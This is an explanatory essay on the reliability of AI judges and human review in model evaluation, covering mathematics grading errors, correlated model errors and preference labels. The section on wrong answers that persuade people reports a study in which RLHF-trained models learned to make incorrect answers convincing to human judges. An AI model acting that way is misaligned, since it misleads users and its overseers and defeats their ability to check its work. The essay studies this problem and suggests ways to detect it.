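Because expert time is scarce, developers often have one language model grade another, but the grader's errors can distort the results. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges grade five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems against the answer key. The two judges ranked different models first. For one model, their scores differed by about 3 points on the easiest problems and 12 on the hardest.

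Two mathematicians reviewed 100 disagreements between the two judges over GPT-5's answers. In 14, the problem or its answer key was faulty. In the others, the older judge, Omni-Judge, was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it did not recognise that two expressions were equivalent. This is strong evidence that Omni-Judge was less accurate, but the mathematicians could not find mistakes that both judges made, because they reviewed only disagreements.

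One faulty problem was to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. The stronger judge, GPT-5 mini, marked this answer wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct.

Adding model judges, like adding human readers, helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a panel's mistakes more alike.

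*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five AI judges to grade a model that coaches dental hygiene students. The study checked whether three cheaper judges agreed with two commercial ones as closely as the commercial ones agreed with each other. It presents this only as a way to choose judges for experts to examine, since judges that share a bias can agree and still be inaccurate. No dental hygiene expert has yet graded the answers. One commercial judge flagged invented facts that no other judge flagged, and comparing the judges cannot show whether it was too strict or the only one to spot real mistakes.

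Using judges from different developers should reduce shared errors, and DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a varied panel of small models matched human ratings better than one large model did. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the judges may still share errors. These errors are more serious when models also learn from the scores. Some training methods reward a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts reach. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such methods by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

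### Wrong answers that persuade people

Unlike a retinal grading network, a language model can make a wrong answer sound convincing to the person judging it. It may learn to do this without anyone intending it, because training on human approval rewards any answer people approve of, even if it is wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes per question to judge the answers. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, so the models would have appeared to improve if judged by approval scores alone. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming tasks.

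People with more time might have caught more of the mistakes. Supporters of debate also reply, reasonably, that an opponent can attack a persuasive falsehood. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. That is encouraging, but their debaters were arguing about a text whose quotations the judges could trust. If the judge cannot check either side's claims, the more fluent debater may win even if it is wrong.

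Researchers can test whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes by planting known mistakes in the answers they review, as a hospital could with old scans. A reviewer who approves many of the planted mistakes is not a reliable judge of the other answers. But the planted mistakes have to be as subtle and well argued as the model's own, and people may be unable to write such mistakes when the model is much better than they are.

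### Questions without a correct answer

Whether a lump is cancerous is a question of fact, even if every available test is imperfect. The decision to operate on an elderly patient with a slow-growing cancer also depends on how that patient weighs a longer life against the side effects. Two well-informed people can weigh these differently without either being mistaken, so no reference standard can exist for that judgment.

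Methods designed for factual questions can give misleading results on tasks that only people can judge. The statistical models that estimate readers' error rates treat disagreement as evidence of error, so they would rate someone with unusual values as an unreliable annotator. A consistency check can show that a model applies its values unevenly, as with the bail decisions, but not which values it should have. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that neither ordinary nor complementary labels are reliable when the correct answer is ambiguous.

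Claims that a model "beats human labels" at satisfying people's preferences should therefore be read carefully. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained large models on preferences between answers to questions about topics such as baking and philosophy. Some of the preferences came from people, and others came from a small model trained on 30% of the human labels. A third model compared the large models' answers with those of a baseline. It chose the answers of the model trained on human labels 53.9% of the time, and those of the model trained with the paper's method 56.6% of the time. This slightly higher score reflects the third model's choices. To find out whether people also prefer those answers, the researchers would have to ask them, and the result could depend on which people they asked.

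The FDA's advice for tests without a reference standard would help here too. Developers could report agreement with a described group of people instead of accuracy, and show how much its members disagreed. They could also separate the factual claims in an answer from its recommendation. For example, an expert can check whether a surgeon's complication rate is 5%, while the patient decides whether that rate is acceptable.

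Evaluating an AI system's behaviour takes both measurement and human judgment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI systems that look for ways to correct bad behaviour in other models. The tests covered ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and the paper cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Somebody first had to decide that those ten behaviours were failures and that the benchmarks measured them well. An automated researcher can then raise the scores efficiently, but people still have to judge whether a model with better scores behaves as they want.
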